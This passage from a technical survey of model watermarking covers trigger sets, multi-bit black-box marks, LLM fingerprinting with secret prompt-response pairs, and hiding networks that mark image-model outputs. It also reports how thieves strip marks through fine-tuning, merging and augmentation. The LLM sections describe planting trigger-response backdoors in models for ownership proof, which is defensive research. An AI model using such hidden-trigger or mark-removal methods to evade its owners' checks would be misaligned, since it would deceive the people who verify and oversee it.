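These are the best results so far against a thief who sees only labels. The watermark also transferred to surrogates with different architectures, where at least 80% of triggers worked on CIFAR-10, and it remained in a second surrogate stolen from the first. It was weaker when the surrogate also learned from the true labels of the training images. About 74% of triggers then worked on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, and 81% worked on CIFAR-100.

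The 500 triggers share one pattern and one label, so the binomial test does not apply to them. The evidence depends on how rarely unmarked models respond to the pattern. Mei and colleagues measured a response rate of 0.32% on CIFAR-10, but only over five runs, which is too few to rule out that an occasional unmarked model responds.

The figures also vary between laboratories. For triggers tied to normal pictures, Zhu and colleagues found 40.8% survival in CIFAR-10 surrogates and Mei and colleagues found 15%, although both used the same network design and full probabilities. Mei and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of a scheme that blends pictures from two classes, and they note that its paper gives both 84.40% and 71.05% for the same conditions. *ComMark* reports a very high success rate in surrogates, but no other laboratory's figures are available for comparison.

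*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) describes TwinMark, a method that uses no triggers. It hides one faint pattern in the scores that a classifier gives to ordinary pictures and another in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that some services return to describe an input. A surrogate that imitates either output also learns its pattern. In ten runs on CIFAR-100, the verifier found the score mark in all ten surrogates that had imitated the scores and in none that had imitated the embeddings. The results for the embedding mark were the reverse. An earlier mark designed for the same purpose was detectable in nine of the ten originals and in none of the surrogates.

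The verifier's queries are ordinary pictures, so a filter for strange inputs would not flag them. But the check requires the suspect service to return full scores or embeddings, and Karim and colleagues do not cover services that return only labels. A service can also defeat the check by transforming its embeddings in a way that keeps them equally useful.

The score mark is fragile once the thief modifies the surrogate. Four of the five removal methods tested erased it in all ten runs. The surrogates lost between 11 and 19 points of accuracy in the process, but unmarked surrogates lost as much under the same treatment. The loss therefore came from the methods, and a gentler one might also erase the mark. The embedding mark survived all five methods.

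## How many bits can be read from a model's answers

A trigger set usually supports only a yes-or-no check. To trace a leaked copy to one customer, the owner needs the answers to encode a message that identifies that customer. A label from C classes carries at most log₂ C bits, so K queries return at most K · log₂ C bits. The minimum number of queries therefore grows with the length of the message.

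| Possible answers | Bits per query, at most | Queries for a 1,024-bit message | Queries to tell a million customers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 309 | 6 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 155 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 103 | 2 |

These figures assume that the model returns every label as intended. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the wrong ones fall evenly on the other classes, each query carries at most

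log₂ C − H(ε) − ε · log₂(C − 1)

bits, where H is the same function as in the capacity bound for bit strings. A hundred triggers in a ten-class model can hold 332 bits. If only 67 still match, which was ChainMarks' average after the attacks of Choi and colleagues, at most 136 bits are left. As a yes-or-no test, the same 67 matches are still overwhelming evidence, so it is easy to see why most owners settle for the yes or no.

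In their 2021 survey, Li and colleagues also attribute the shortage of multi-bit black-box marks to the "lower expressivity" of a model's answers. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models* (Abduljabbar and Younis, 2026) still reports few such marks, yet its comparison labels eight of thirteen purely black-box schemes multi-bit. Three of the eight mark models that output pictures. The others include the stamped and noisy triggers of Zhang and colleagues, which all share one label, so the verifier can read only a yes or no from them.

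### One bit per key image

The first complete scheme for reading a message through queries was *BlackMarks* (2019), by the three designers of DeepSigns. It works on a finished classifier:

1. The owner runs pictures through the model, records the scores it gives to each class, and clusters the classes into two groups. One group stands for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each message bit, the owner alters a picture slightly so that the model moves it into a class from the right group. These altered pictures are the key images.
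3. The owner fine-tunes the model on the key images and their labels.
4. A filter then keeps only key images that separate the marked model from the unmarked one.
5. To read the message, the verifier sends the key images and looks up the group of each predicted class.

The payload is H = K · log₂ B, where K is the number of key images and B is the number of groups. With two groups, each query returns one bit, even if the model has 1,000 classes and could in principle return almost ten. Grouping reduces the payload but lets the mark tolerate some classification errors. When researchers clustered the CIFAR-10 classes this way, one group contained the vehicles and the other the animals, so the bit is still correct if an altered copy of the model classifies a marked "truck" as a "ship".

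The messages were 20 to 50 bits long, and the classifiers were for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed, and a later paper puts the usual drop at about 0.1%.

### An unrelated model that nearly matched

*BlackMarks* also reports how unmarked models answered the owner's key images. If each bit were a fair coin toss, an unrelated model would get about half of them wrong, but one unrelated ImageNet model got only one bit of a 50-bit message wrong (2%). The scheme accepts a claim only when every bit is right, so it would have wrongly accepted a claim on this model if that bit had also been right.

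For fair coins, the probability of 49 or more matches out of 50 is about 5 × 10^−14, so the coin-toss assumption cannot hold for this model. If each bit instead matches by chance with probability 0.98, the observed rate, all 50 match with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 bits with one mismatch, and a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a perfect match runs from 0.4% to 97%. Even 0.4% is far above the 10^−15 that 50 fair bits would give.

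At a chance-match rate of 0.98, a match on one watermark bit provides only 0.03 bits of evidence, and matches on all 50 provide about 1.5. The owner would need 228 matches without a miss to push the p-value below 0.01. The high threshold that Lukas and colleagues measured for this scheme on ImageNet is consistent with this.

The likely cause is the way the owner makes the key images. An image altered so that one network assigns it a certain class often gets the same class from other networks, and with two groups an unrelated model only has to pick a class in the right half. Choosing the message at random doesn't prevent this, because the owner chose each image to fit its bit, which makes any similar model more likely to give the right answer.

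### Choosing the pictures before the message

The scheme in *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*, for models on phones and other devices, removes this weakness, although Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens designed it to give each user a separate mark. With *BlackMarks*, each message needs its own key images, so an owner tracing a leaked copy would have to try every user's set in turn. Leroux and colleagues use the same key images for all copies and vary the answers.

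A later scheme reuses the two groups of classes from the earlier one. To make a key image, it averages two training pictures, one from each group, and adjusts the result until the model gives high scores to both classes and low scores to all others. This puts the key image on the border between a 0 and a 1. A few seconds of fine-tuning the model then moves each key image to the side that the user's message requires. Thirty key images carry one bit each, which allows 2^30 different copies, or about a billion.

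| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time to mark a copy | Bits wrong after further training | Bits wrong after more thorough retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 98.6% | 2 s | up to 2 of 30 | up to 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 91.8% | 8 s | up to 2 | up to 1 |
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 77.5% | 47 s | up to 3 | up to 10 |

The pictures exist before any message does, so random strings work here as random labels do for ordinary triggers, and an unrelated model matches each bit with probability 1/2. This scheme lowers accuracy by up to two points, much more than the earlier one does.

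Extraction errors also reduce the number of users that a 30-bit string can reliably distinguish. If three bits are wrong, 4,526 of the roughly one billion possible strings are at least as close to the extracted string as the true one is. With a million users and random strings, about four innocent users would match at least as well as the leaker. With a thousand users, the chance of one or more such matches is about 0.4%. In the worst retraining result, 10 of the 30 bits were wrong. The capacity bound then allows only two or three readable bits, and the p-value of the match is only 0.05. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to the strings, which would reduce the number of users the strings can distinguish.

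*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) uses a shorter message and more queries to read it. Its ten-bit marks can distinguish 1,024 customers. Each bit has its own trigger, such as a noise pattern at a fixed place in the picture. The verifier sends many inputs with that trigger and counts the bit as present if enough of them produce the expected response. The same design worked for a classifier, an image generator and a text model, where triggers such as "##" made the model answer "Yes."

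Li, Zhao and colleagues propose spreading an identity message over several rounds of verification when it is too long for one.

### Without key images, and without readable bits

Crafted key images burden the owner, who has to store them and keep them secret. *Universal BlackMarks* (Li, Zhang and Barni, 2023) proposes a multi-bit black-box mark that needs no key images.

Li and Wang kept the triggers but derived them from the owner's identity. A hash function turns the identity string into the last two codes of a chain, and a second hash function computes each earlier code from the two codes after it. A public rule turns each code into a picture and a label. The owner reveals codes from the front of the chain, and nobody who sees them can compute the later ones.

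The scheme has a formula for how many identities one model can hold, which takes the lower of two limits. The first is N̂/N, where N is the number of triggers each identity uses and N̂ is the most triggers the model can learn before its accuracy drops below an acceptable level. The second comes from collisions, where two codes give nearly identical pictures with different labels. It depends on how many codes exist, how many of them produce pictures too similar to tell apart, and how often two labels differ, which is (C − 1)/C for labels chosen at random from C classes.

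In the experiments, lost accuracy always limited capacity before collisions did. Accuracy fell more on MNIST and Caltech101, which has 101 classes, than on the other two tasks.

This capacity counts identities, which the verifier cannot recover from the model's answers because the hash functions are one-way. The verifier can only check an identity that someone puts forward, so the owner can tie a long name or a signature to the model even though the check returns only yes or no.

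Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, put a readable message somewhere other than the predicted label. They trace two faults of backdoor marks, the wrong answers they plant and the ease of forging them, to the fact that such marks are zero-bit. Their own mark is in the model's feature attribution, an estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. A verifier can compute one with queries alone:

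1. Divide a trigger picture into parts, for example a grid of squares.
2. Send many copies with different squares hidden, and note how the model's answers change.
3. Fit a linear formula that gives each square a weight, positive if showing it supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it.
4. Read the sign of each weight as one bit.

The owner trains the model so that these signs spell out the message, while the prediction for the trigger stays correct. A picture with 256 squares can hold 256 bits. This does not break the log₂ C ceiling, because an ordinary linear fit with 256 unknown weights takes at least 256 answers, so a longer message still requires more queries. The advantage is that the owner no longer has to train the model to make mistakes.

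### One prompt, a long answer

A language model answers in text, so the maximum number of bits per query is much higher. The text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a single token could carry up to 17 bits, and a 200-token reply could carry up to about 3,400.

Owners mark such models by fine-tuning them on secret prompt-response pairs. The literature calls these pairs "fingerprints", but they are watermarks in the sense used here because the owner adds them to the model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model gives the secret response only to the complete prompt.

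Most schemes use very little of the available capacity. Instructional Fingerprinting, a common baseline, uses eight prompts that all produce the same random string. *DNF* (2026) trains its model to return one fixed phrase, "I AM A LIVE". Adding prompts to such a scheme adds no bits to the message, because the response is always the same. Chain&Hash instead uses ordinary questions, with a hash function choosing a different one-token answer to each.

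Two designs put more into a single reply. In *EditMF* (2025), the owner's bits select an invented fact, such as the protagonist of a novel that doesn't exist, and the verifier asks for the name. One correct name is enough to prove the claim, so the number of bits depends on how many names the owner could have picked. The survey also describes ImF, which hides an encoded message in the wording of a fluent reply and then rewrites the prompt until the two make sense together. Of these schemes, ImF comes closest to using the capacity of a long answer.

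### How many pairs a model can hold

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, embedded 24,576 key-response pairs in the open model Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its quality. Earlier schemes had embedded up to about a hundred.

The difficulty is that natural prompts and random answers do not mix. Prompts made of random tokens do little damage, but a provider can easily filter them out. When the prompts are natural English and the answers are random tokens, quality drops sharply after 256 pairs, because the model has to learn replies that it considers almost impossible. Nasery and colleagues therefore choose answers that are unusual but plausible:

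1. Take an ordinary prompt and list the model's possible next tokens from the most to the least probable.
2. Go down the list until the tokens passed add up to 80% of the probability. This set is called the nucleus.
3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random and make it the secret answer.

For instance, a marked model might reply "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. The unmarked model gave the chosen token an average probability of 1.4%.

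Two safeguards protect the model's other abilities during the fine-tuning. After each step, the owner moves the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. The owner also uses text written by the original model for a quarter of the training data. The table shows the effect of each choice for 1,024 pairs. The score is an average over six standard tests, and survival is the share of pairs left after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions.

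| Secret answer | Safeguards | Test score | Pairs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Just outside the nucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Just outside the nucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of answer matters more than the safeguards. The safeguards raise the score but make the pairs easier to forget. Simulating the fine-tuning while embedding the pairs, much as Mei and colleagues simulate the theft of a classifier, raised survival from 97.1% to 99.3%.

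Each answer is one of three tokens, so a pair can carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and 24,576 pairs can carry about 39,000 bits. That is more than four times the longest message in the white-box schemes described earlier, but the network is thousands of times larger and the verifier needs 24,576 queries to read the whole message. Nasery and colleagues can extend the answer to a whole sentence, but this adds no capacity because the model generates the rest by itself once the first token is fixed.

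The random choice among three tokens also limits false matches. Whatever an unrelated model answers, it hits the secret token with probability at most 1/3. For M pairs and a threshold of m matches, Nasery and colleagues bound the false-positive rate by

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/3)²).

With 100 pairs, 49 matches bring the bound below 1%. With 1,024 pairs, 445 matches, or 43%, bring it below one in a billion. Leroux's scheme gives the same protection, as its questions also come first and its answers are picked at random. In practice, unrelated models match less often than the bound allows, because most gave the secret token a probability well under 10%.

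### Different pairs for different customers

An owner can put a different selection of pairs in each customer's copy and use the selection as the message. Customers who compare their copies could find and suppress the pairs on which they differ, so Nasery and colleagues let the selections overlap. They include each pair in each copy with a fixed probability. For each pair that the suspect model reproduces, the verifier adds a point to every customer whose copy was assigned that pair. The customer with the most points is the likely source.

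In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, this method identified at least one of the three almost every time, provided there were more than 2,048 pairs in all and about 500 in each copy. Eleven bits are enough to number 2,048 copies, so nearly all of this payload is redundancy to resist collusion.

The number of pairs that guarantees success grows in proportion to 2^K · K^(K+1) for K colluders, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of copies. For a fixed number of copies, going from two colluders to three multiplies the number of pairs by about 20, and going from three to four by about 25. Adding customers therefore requires few extra pairs, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical as coalitions grow. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small, because a coalition of K has to run K models for every query.

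### How many survive fine-tuning

When Nasery and colleagues embedded 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. That leaves more than 4,900 matches, far above the roughly 3,020 needed to bring the false-positive bound below one in a billion. As the owner adds pairs, a smaller share survives, but the number of survivors still rises. Models with one billion and three billion weights kept about half of the 8,192 pairs. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer pairs than fine-tuning on Alpaca, presumably because the mathematics prompts look less like the secret ones.

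Some pairs also fail when the model is given a system prompt or merged with another model. With 1,024 pairs, adding a system prompt cut the matches from 99.2% to 55.1%, but only to 98.5% when the owner had trained the model with such prompts. A copy merged in equal parts with a related model kept about 61%. Both 55.1% and 61% are still above the 43% threshold.

Results from other laboratories range from complete survival to complete loss. *FPEdit* (2025) embeds only ten pairs in LLaMA2-7B, an older open model, and retains 94–100% of them. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) finds nearly perfect retention in most of its models after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations. In *KinGuard*'s (2026) tests, two rounds of fine-tuning erased Chain&Hash entirely and left Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. The Chain&Hash result fits the poor survival of random answers to English prompts in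 the table above. *KinGuard* also reports that merging rapidly erases Instructional Fingerprinting, while Nasery and colleagues cite work that found the same marks fairly robust to merging.

*PREE* (2025) tested mark sets of two sizes in two models, and its results are evidence against the idea that larger sets are harder to keep. The table gives the share of marks the verifier recovered.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA3-8B, 250 marks | LLaMA3-8B, 500 marks | Qwen2.5-7B, 250 marks | Qwen2.5-7B, 500 marks |
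|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Alpaca, 1,000 examples | 69% | 92% | 76% | 97% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 55% | 91% | 63% | 95% |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 52% | 92% | 64% | 92% |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 53% | 89% | 59% | 92% |

The paper calls recovery consistently high, but this is true only of the set of 500 marks. In the set of 250, fine-tuning erased up to 44% of the marks that had worked before. Size alone can hardly explain why the larger set did so much better. The model may have learned one set more thoroughly than the other.

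Part of the disagreement arises because papers use "fingerprint success rate" for different measures. In *DNF*, it is the share of prompts that return the secret response. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), it is the share of five complete ownership checks that succeed. A model that has lost 40% of its 1,024 pairs scores 60% on the first measure and can score 100% on the second. The second shows whether the owner can still prove a claim, but not how much of a message is left. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which re-tests Nasery's scheme with 1,024 pairs, counts exact matches and then applies a threshold, so readers can check both the count and the verdict.

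*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* has the owner mark all the model's answers in one domain, in this case French, so the scheme doesn't depend on secret pairs that could be lost from the model. The verifier looks for the mark across 1,000 replies of up to 200 tokens each.

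## Marking every output of an image-processing model

The marks in the last two sections appear only when the verifier makes the right query. If a model returns pictures, the owner can mark all of them, and a verifier can then check any picture without querying the model. Much of this work concerns image-processing models, which take a picture and return an altered version, for example with rain streaks removed from a photograph (deraining) or ribs removed from a chest X-ray. Their training data is expensive because each example needs a whole picture that is correct in every pixel, rather than just a label.

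Trigger sets also work for image-processing models. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks in Image Processing*, by Quan, Teng and colleagues, marks networks that remove noise or enlarge pictures, and checks for the mark through queries. *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), introduced the first box-free scheme for image processing. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed three kinds of trigger in 2018.

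### A hiding network behind the model

The owner leaves the model as it is and places a second network, the hiding network, after it on the server:

1. A user sends a picture a, and the model M produces its answer b.
2. The hiding network H turns b into b′, which looks the same but contains a faint mark.
3. The server returns only b′.
4. To check a picture, the owner runs it through a secret extractor network R, which returns the mark.

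The mark, called δ, is the same for every output and can be a picture. Zhang and colleagues hid the logo of AAAI, an AI conference, in X-rays, and hid a colour picture of a flower in photographs with the rain removed.

The method developed from a cruder idea, a visible stamp on every output. A surrogate trained on stamped pictures would reproduce the stamp, but the stamp would also spoil the pictures for paying customers, and a thief could edit it out. The hidden mark is meant to have the same effect on a surrogate without either drawback.

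### Training the hiding network and the extractor

The owner trains H and R together on a combined loss, L = L_emb + λ · L_ext, with λ = 1.

The embedding loss L_emb measures how much H changes the picture and is a weighted sum of three terms. The first, with weight 1, is the squared difference between the pixels of b and b′. The second, also with weight 1, compares the activations that b and b′ produce in a pretrained image classifier, which tracks visible similarity better than pixel differences do. The third, with weight 0.01, falls when H fools a discriminator network trained to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

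The extraction loss measures how well R reads the mark. Leaving out the averaging over pixels, it is

L_ext = Σ ‖R(b′) − δ‖² + Σ ‖R(x) − δ₀‖² + Σ ‖R(b′₁) − R(b′₂)‖².

The first sum makes R return the mark from marked pictures. The second makes R return a blank image, δ₀, from any unmarked picture x, either a user's input or a raw output of the model. The third makes R return the same output from any two marked pictures.

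The blank image is essential because an R trained only on marked pictures could reach a perfect score by ignoring its input and always returning the logo. When Zhang and colleagues left out the second sum, their extractor also found a mark in unmarked pictures, and the mark it found in the model's raw outputs closely resembled the real one. Such an extractor would find the owner's logo in everybody's pictures, so a match would prove nothing. Without the third sum, the extractor recovered only a weak mark, or none, from a surrogate's outputs.

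With all the terms included, the mark was nearly invisible and easy to read. The usual measure of picture quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher is better. Zhang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the extracted picture's correlation with the real mark was above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Hidden picture | PSNR | Typical change per pixel, out of 255 levels | Average correlation | Success |
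|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Logo | 47.89 dB | About 1 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| Deraining | Flower | 39.98 dB | About 2.6 | 0.9966 | 100% |

### A logo is not a long message

The 2020 paper calls the hidden logo a high-capacity mark, in contrast to older image watermarks of a few dozen bits. But the number of bits needed to store a logo is not its payload in the sense used so far. As with DICTION's 256 bits, the trained extractor may supply the message, in which case the output only has to be recognizable as marked. The extractor that produced logos even from unmarked pictures shows that this is possible.

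An owner who wants to trace leaks therefore cannot assume that a hidden logo distinguishes customers. The binomial test does not apply either, so the owner has to measure the false-match rate. The tests above used only 100 pictures per task.

### Why a surrogate learns the mark

Surrogate models usually lose trigger-based watermarks because a thief's ordinary queries never include the triggers. In this scheme, every output the thief collects contains the watermark.

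Suppose H adds the same hidden pattern δ to every output b, so that b′ = b + δ. The thief trains a surrogate on pairs (a, b′), penalising any difference between its output and b′. A surrogate that learned the task perfectly but left out the mark would return b, so every output would be off by δ. Adding δ would remove the remaining loss, and any network that can produce b can do this with one extra addition. The incentive to learn the mark comes from the training data, so it should apply to a surrogate of any design.

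The argument has two gaps. A trained hiding network doesn't have to add exactly the same pattern to every picture, so its mark may be harder for the surrogate to learn than a fixed δ. The surrogate also gains little by learning the mark, because the marks above change a typical pixel by one to three levels, and the surrogate's ordinary errors can easily be larger than that. The argument gives a reason to expect some trace of the mark in the surrogate's pictures, but not necessarily one clean enough to read.

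### The extractor has to see a surrogate first

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogate models of four architectures on marked outputs from both tasks. At first, the surrogates did not reproduce the mark cleanly enough for the extractor to find it in any of their images.

They attributed this to the extractor having been trained only on clean marked pictures, whereas a surrogate's output mixes the mark with the surrogate's own errors. They therefore added a second training stage, in which the owner trains one surrogate on the marked outputs, as a thief would, then adds its pictures to the extractor's marked examples and trains the extractor further. The hiding network stays the same, so an owner could presumably do this even after the service has opened, and the mark in earlier outputs would still be readable.

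The rehearsal surrogate was a UNet, a network with shortcuts from early to late layers, trained to minimize squared pixel error. The next table shows the share of pictures from which the mark could be read when the thief used the same loss. The last column is for a conventional 64-bit image watermark that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Surrogate's design | Logo or flower, first stage only | X-rays, both stages | Deraining, both stages | Conventional 64-bit mark, either task |
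|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 0% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 residual blocks | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 residual blocks | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| UNet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The UNet row is the least informative about the new scheme, because the extractor had been trained against a UNet surrogate. The other three rows show that training against one surrogate also works against surrogates with different architectures.

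A thief can also choose a different training loss. In this test all the surrogates were UNets.

| Thief's loss | X-rays, first stage only | Deraining, first stage only | X-rays, both stages | Deraining, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel error | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Absolute error and a discriminator | 98% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared pixel error | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
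| Squared error and a discriminator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perceptual | 0% | 24% | 88% | 86% |
| Perceptual and a discriminator | 0% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

The row for squared error with a discriminator is good evidence for the inheritance argument, because an extractor with no rehearsal could read the mark from every picture those surrogates produced. The mark was probably present in the other cases too, but the extractor could not read it reliably. The perceptual loss gave the lowest rates after rehearsal, perhaps because it compares a classifier's activations instead of pixels, so a surrogate gains less by copying a faint pixel pattern.

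The conventional mark survived only in UNet surrogates, and marks hidden in a picture's frequency components did not survive in any surrogate. The hidden logo survived in more surrogates, but the conventional mark carries a 64-bit message and gives stronger evidence where it can be read. If the owner fixed the bits beforehand and they all match, the p-value is 2^−64, or about 5 × 10^−20.

The second stage could in principle teach the extractor to return the logo for any picture with the flaws typical of a surrogate's output, even if that surrogate was trained on somebody else's unmarked data. All the surrogate pictures in the extractor's training came from a surrogate of a marked model, and the examples for which it had to return a blank were ordinary inputs and outputs. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a different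 group, trains a second surrogate on unmarked outputs and requires the extractor to return noise for its pictures. The extractor still read the mark from at least 99% of the pictures that surrogates of marked models produced, across three designs and six losses.

### If the thief takes the model itself

A hiding network protects the outputs of a model offered as a service. If a thief copies the model's weights but not the hiding network, the copy produces unmarked images and the owner has no watermark to extract. Zhang and colleagues considered this case outside their main concern because owners seldom need to hand over the model and can encrypt it if they do.

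*Watermarking Neural Networks with Watermarked Images*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), describes a company whose customer runs its product as a commercial service without permission. The company can see the service's pictures but not its weights. Adding a mark after the model has produced a picture doesn't help, because that mark doesn't depend on the model's internals. Wu and colleagues therefore train the model itself to produce marked pictures.

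The model and the extractor train at the same time, and the total loss is the model's ordinary task loss plus a watermark loss. The watermark loss has three parts, each an average of absolute differences:

- From the model's own outputs, with the correct key, the extractor should return the mark. This part has a weight of 1.
- From any other picture, it should return an all-zero image. This part has a weight of 0.5.
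- From the model's own outputs but with a wrong key, it should also return an all-zero image, again with a weight of 0.5.

Training adjusts the extractor to reduce only the watermark loss and the model to reduce both losses. The owner then releases the model and keeps the extractor and key secret.

The key is a grid of 64 × 64 bits that the extractor takes as a second input. Bits in the same 4 × 4 block are equal, which leaves 256 free bits. During training, each wrong key differs from the right one in at most eight bits, so the extractor has to learn to reject keys that are almost right. A thief who stole the extractor would therefore still need the key to find the mark.

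Wu and colleagues marked models for five tasks, with training sets of 380 to 180,000 pictures. They hid either a black-and-white QR code or a colour picture, each 64 × 64 pixels, in 256 × 256 outputs. The next table gives the structural similarity between a marked picture and its unmarked counterpart for one example of each.

| Task | QR code | Colour picture |
|---|---|---|
| Colourisation | 0.975 | 0.955 |
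| Fourfold enlargement | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| Paint transfer | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Image editing | 0.886 | 0.917 |
| Labelling the regions of a scene | 0.809 | 0.718 |

Zhang's hiding network scored 0.99 on this measure, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A hiding network slightly alters a finished picture, whereas here the marked and unmarked pictures come from two separately trained models, which would differ somewhat even without a mark. The scene-labelling model did worst with both marks. Its outputs are maps of flat colour patches, which fits the idea that output entropy limits what a picture can hide.

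The mark's nominal size is again a poor measure of its payload. A 64 × 64 pixel QR code has 4,096 black or white squares, but the extractor trains on a single fixed code and may have memorized it.

The two designs protect against different thefts:

| What the thief has | Separate hiding network | Mark trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, without the hiding network | Copy's pictures are unmarked | Copy's pictures are marked |
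| The service's answers, used to train a surrogate | Mark readable in 86–100% of pictures after both stages | Not established |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the schemes and judged that only marks from the separate hiding network survive in surrogate models. That judgement has some credibility because Wu also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Joint training does not fully solve the problem of stolen weights either, because a thief can continue training the model. Fei and colleagues found that this easily removed most earlier box-free marks.

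Joint training also makes the model slower to train, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who chose a separate network for that reason. In their tests, the marks from Wu's models were also harder to read. A colour picture extracted from a paint-transfer model had a PSNR of 26.16 dB with Wu's scheme and 35.22 dB with a hiding network. The gap was much smaller for a black-and-white mark, where 0.31% and 0.27% of the bits were wrong, respectively. Some of Wu's marked pictures also had visible flaws, such as small green dots.

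The hiding-network group also trained one network to remove the ribs from an X-ray and hide the mark in the same step. The network's PSNR was 24.49 dB, compared with 25.81 dB for an unmarked model, so its squared error was about 35% higher. Structural similarity was 0.91 for both. The extended version of the work, *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021), includes a self-watermarked model of this kind.

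### What happens to the pictures afterwards

A box-free mark has to survive the edits people make to the pictures. To prepare their extractor, Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied noise, resizing, JPEG compression and flipping to the hiding network's output during training, before the extractor received it. The extractor could then read the mark in 93.7% to 99.4% of pictures after fairly strong compression (a quality setting of 50), and in 78% to 99% of pictures shrunk to half their width and height, depending on the mark and the task.

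They also found that both older designs leave regular traces in the fine detail of their pictures, even when a viewer notices nothing. These traces make the mark easier to detect and also make it fragile. A person with only the marked pictures could process them so that 42% to 54% of the bits came out wrong with either older design, which is close to guessing. With the 2023 hiding network, built to avoid such traces, at most 0.02% of the bits were wrong after the same treatment.

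### When the thief rotates or crops the training pictures

Most people who train image networks randomly rotate, crop or resize the examples to help the network generalise. A thief may do the same with stolen pairs, whether or not they intend to remove a watermark. The 2021 extension acknowledges that the mark does not survive this. In *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the extractor read the mark from 0% of the surrogate's pictures, whatever the surrogate's design or loss and even after the second training stage.

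The watermark fails because the inheritance argument assumes that the mark is the same in every training example. If the thief rotates each pair by a different angle, the mark in the output rotates too, and the surrogate cannot infer the angle from the input. The mark then acts as random noise, and the surrogate minimizes its average loss by ignoring it.

Neither a repeated pattern nor a flat colour works as a watermark that must survive cropping and rotation. Zhang and colleagues tried repeating a small pattern across the whole picture, but cropping still shifts the pattern and rotation still turns it, and they could extract nothing. A single flat colour would look the same after any crop or rotation, but the extractor could then return that colour for every picture, marked or unmarked, by setting its weights to zero and storing the colour in a fixed offset.

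Their solution was to attach the mark to things in the picture. An edge remains an edge after rotation, and it appears in the input as well as the answer, so a surrogate can learn that edges carry a certain tint. The scheme works as follows:

1. A code turns the owner's message into one colour.
2. A standard edge detector finds the edges in the model's output.
3. The owner draws a second image with the edges in the chosen colour on a white background.
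4. A hiding network hides this image in the output.
5. To read a picture, the extractor recovers the coloured edges, and the verifier averages their colour and decodes the message.

For a model that turns photographs of faces into pencil portraits, Zhang and colleagues used the eyes in place of edges.

Training covers flips, rotations, crops and resizing. Introducing them all at once produced images with obviously wrong colours, so the owner adds them one at a time, letting the networks adapt to each.

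The next table compares the uniform mark with the edge mark on deraining, for the same four surrogate designs as before.

| How the thief trained | Extractor's training | Uniform mark | Edge mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the stolen pairs unchanged | First stage only | 0% | 45–84% |
| On the stolen pairs unchanged | Both stages | 100% | 100% |
| With rotation, cropping and resizing | First stage only | 0% | 0% |
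| With rotation, cropping and resizing | Both stages | 0% | 95–99% |

There were no false positives. The thief's choice of loss mattered only when it was the perceptual loss. The extractor then read the edge mark from 57% of pictures after rotation and cropping, compared with 96% to 99% for the other five losses. The rehearsal mattered even more here than before, since almost nothing was readable without it. The marked pictures had a PSNR of 37.86 dB, a typical change of about 3.3 levels per pixel, so this mark is slightly stronger than the uniform one.

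Zhang and colleagues also considered thieves with clean data. When half of a surrogate's training pairs were unmarked, the extractor succeeded on 68% of the surrogate's outputs. It succeeded on 78% after the thief had trained the surrogate further on an equally large set of unmarked pairs. A thief with thousands of matched clean pairs, however, has less need to steal a model. When the thief's unmarked pictures did not match the stolen inputs, the success rate fell to 43%, but the surrogate's quality also fell, from 32.3 to 28.9 dB.

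### About eleven bits

The edge mark carries a message in the strict sense because the owner picks the colours at random during training. The extractor therefore cannot memorise them and has to read them from the picture.

The payload is small. If neighbouring code colours are t levels apart in each of the red, green and blue channels, there are about (255/t)³ colours, and the message has

log₂ (255/t)³ bits.

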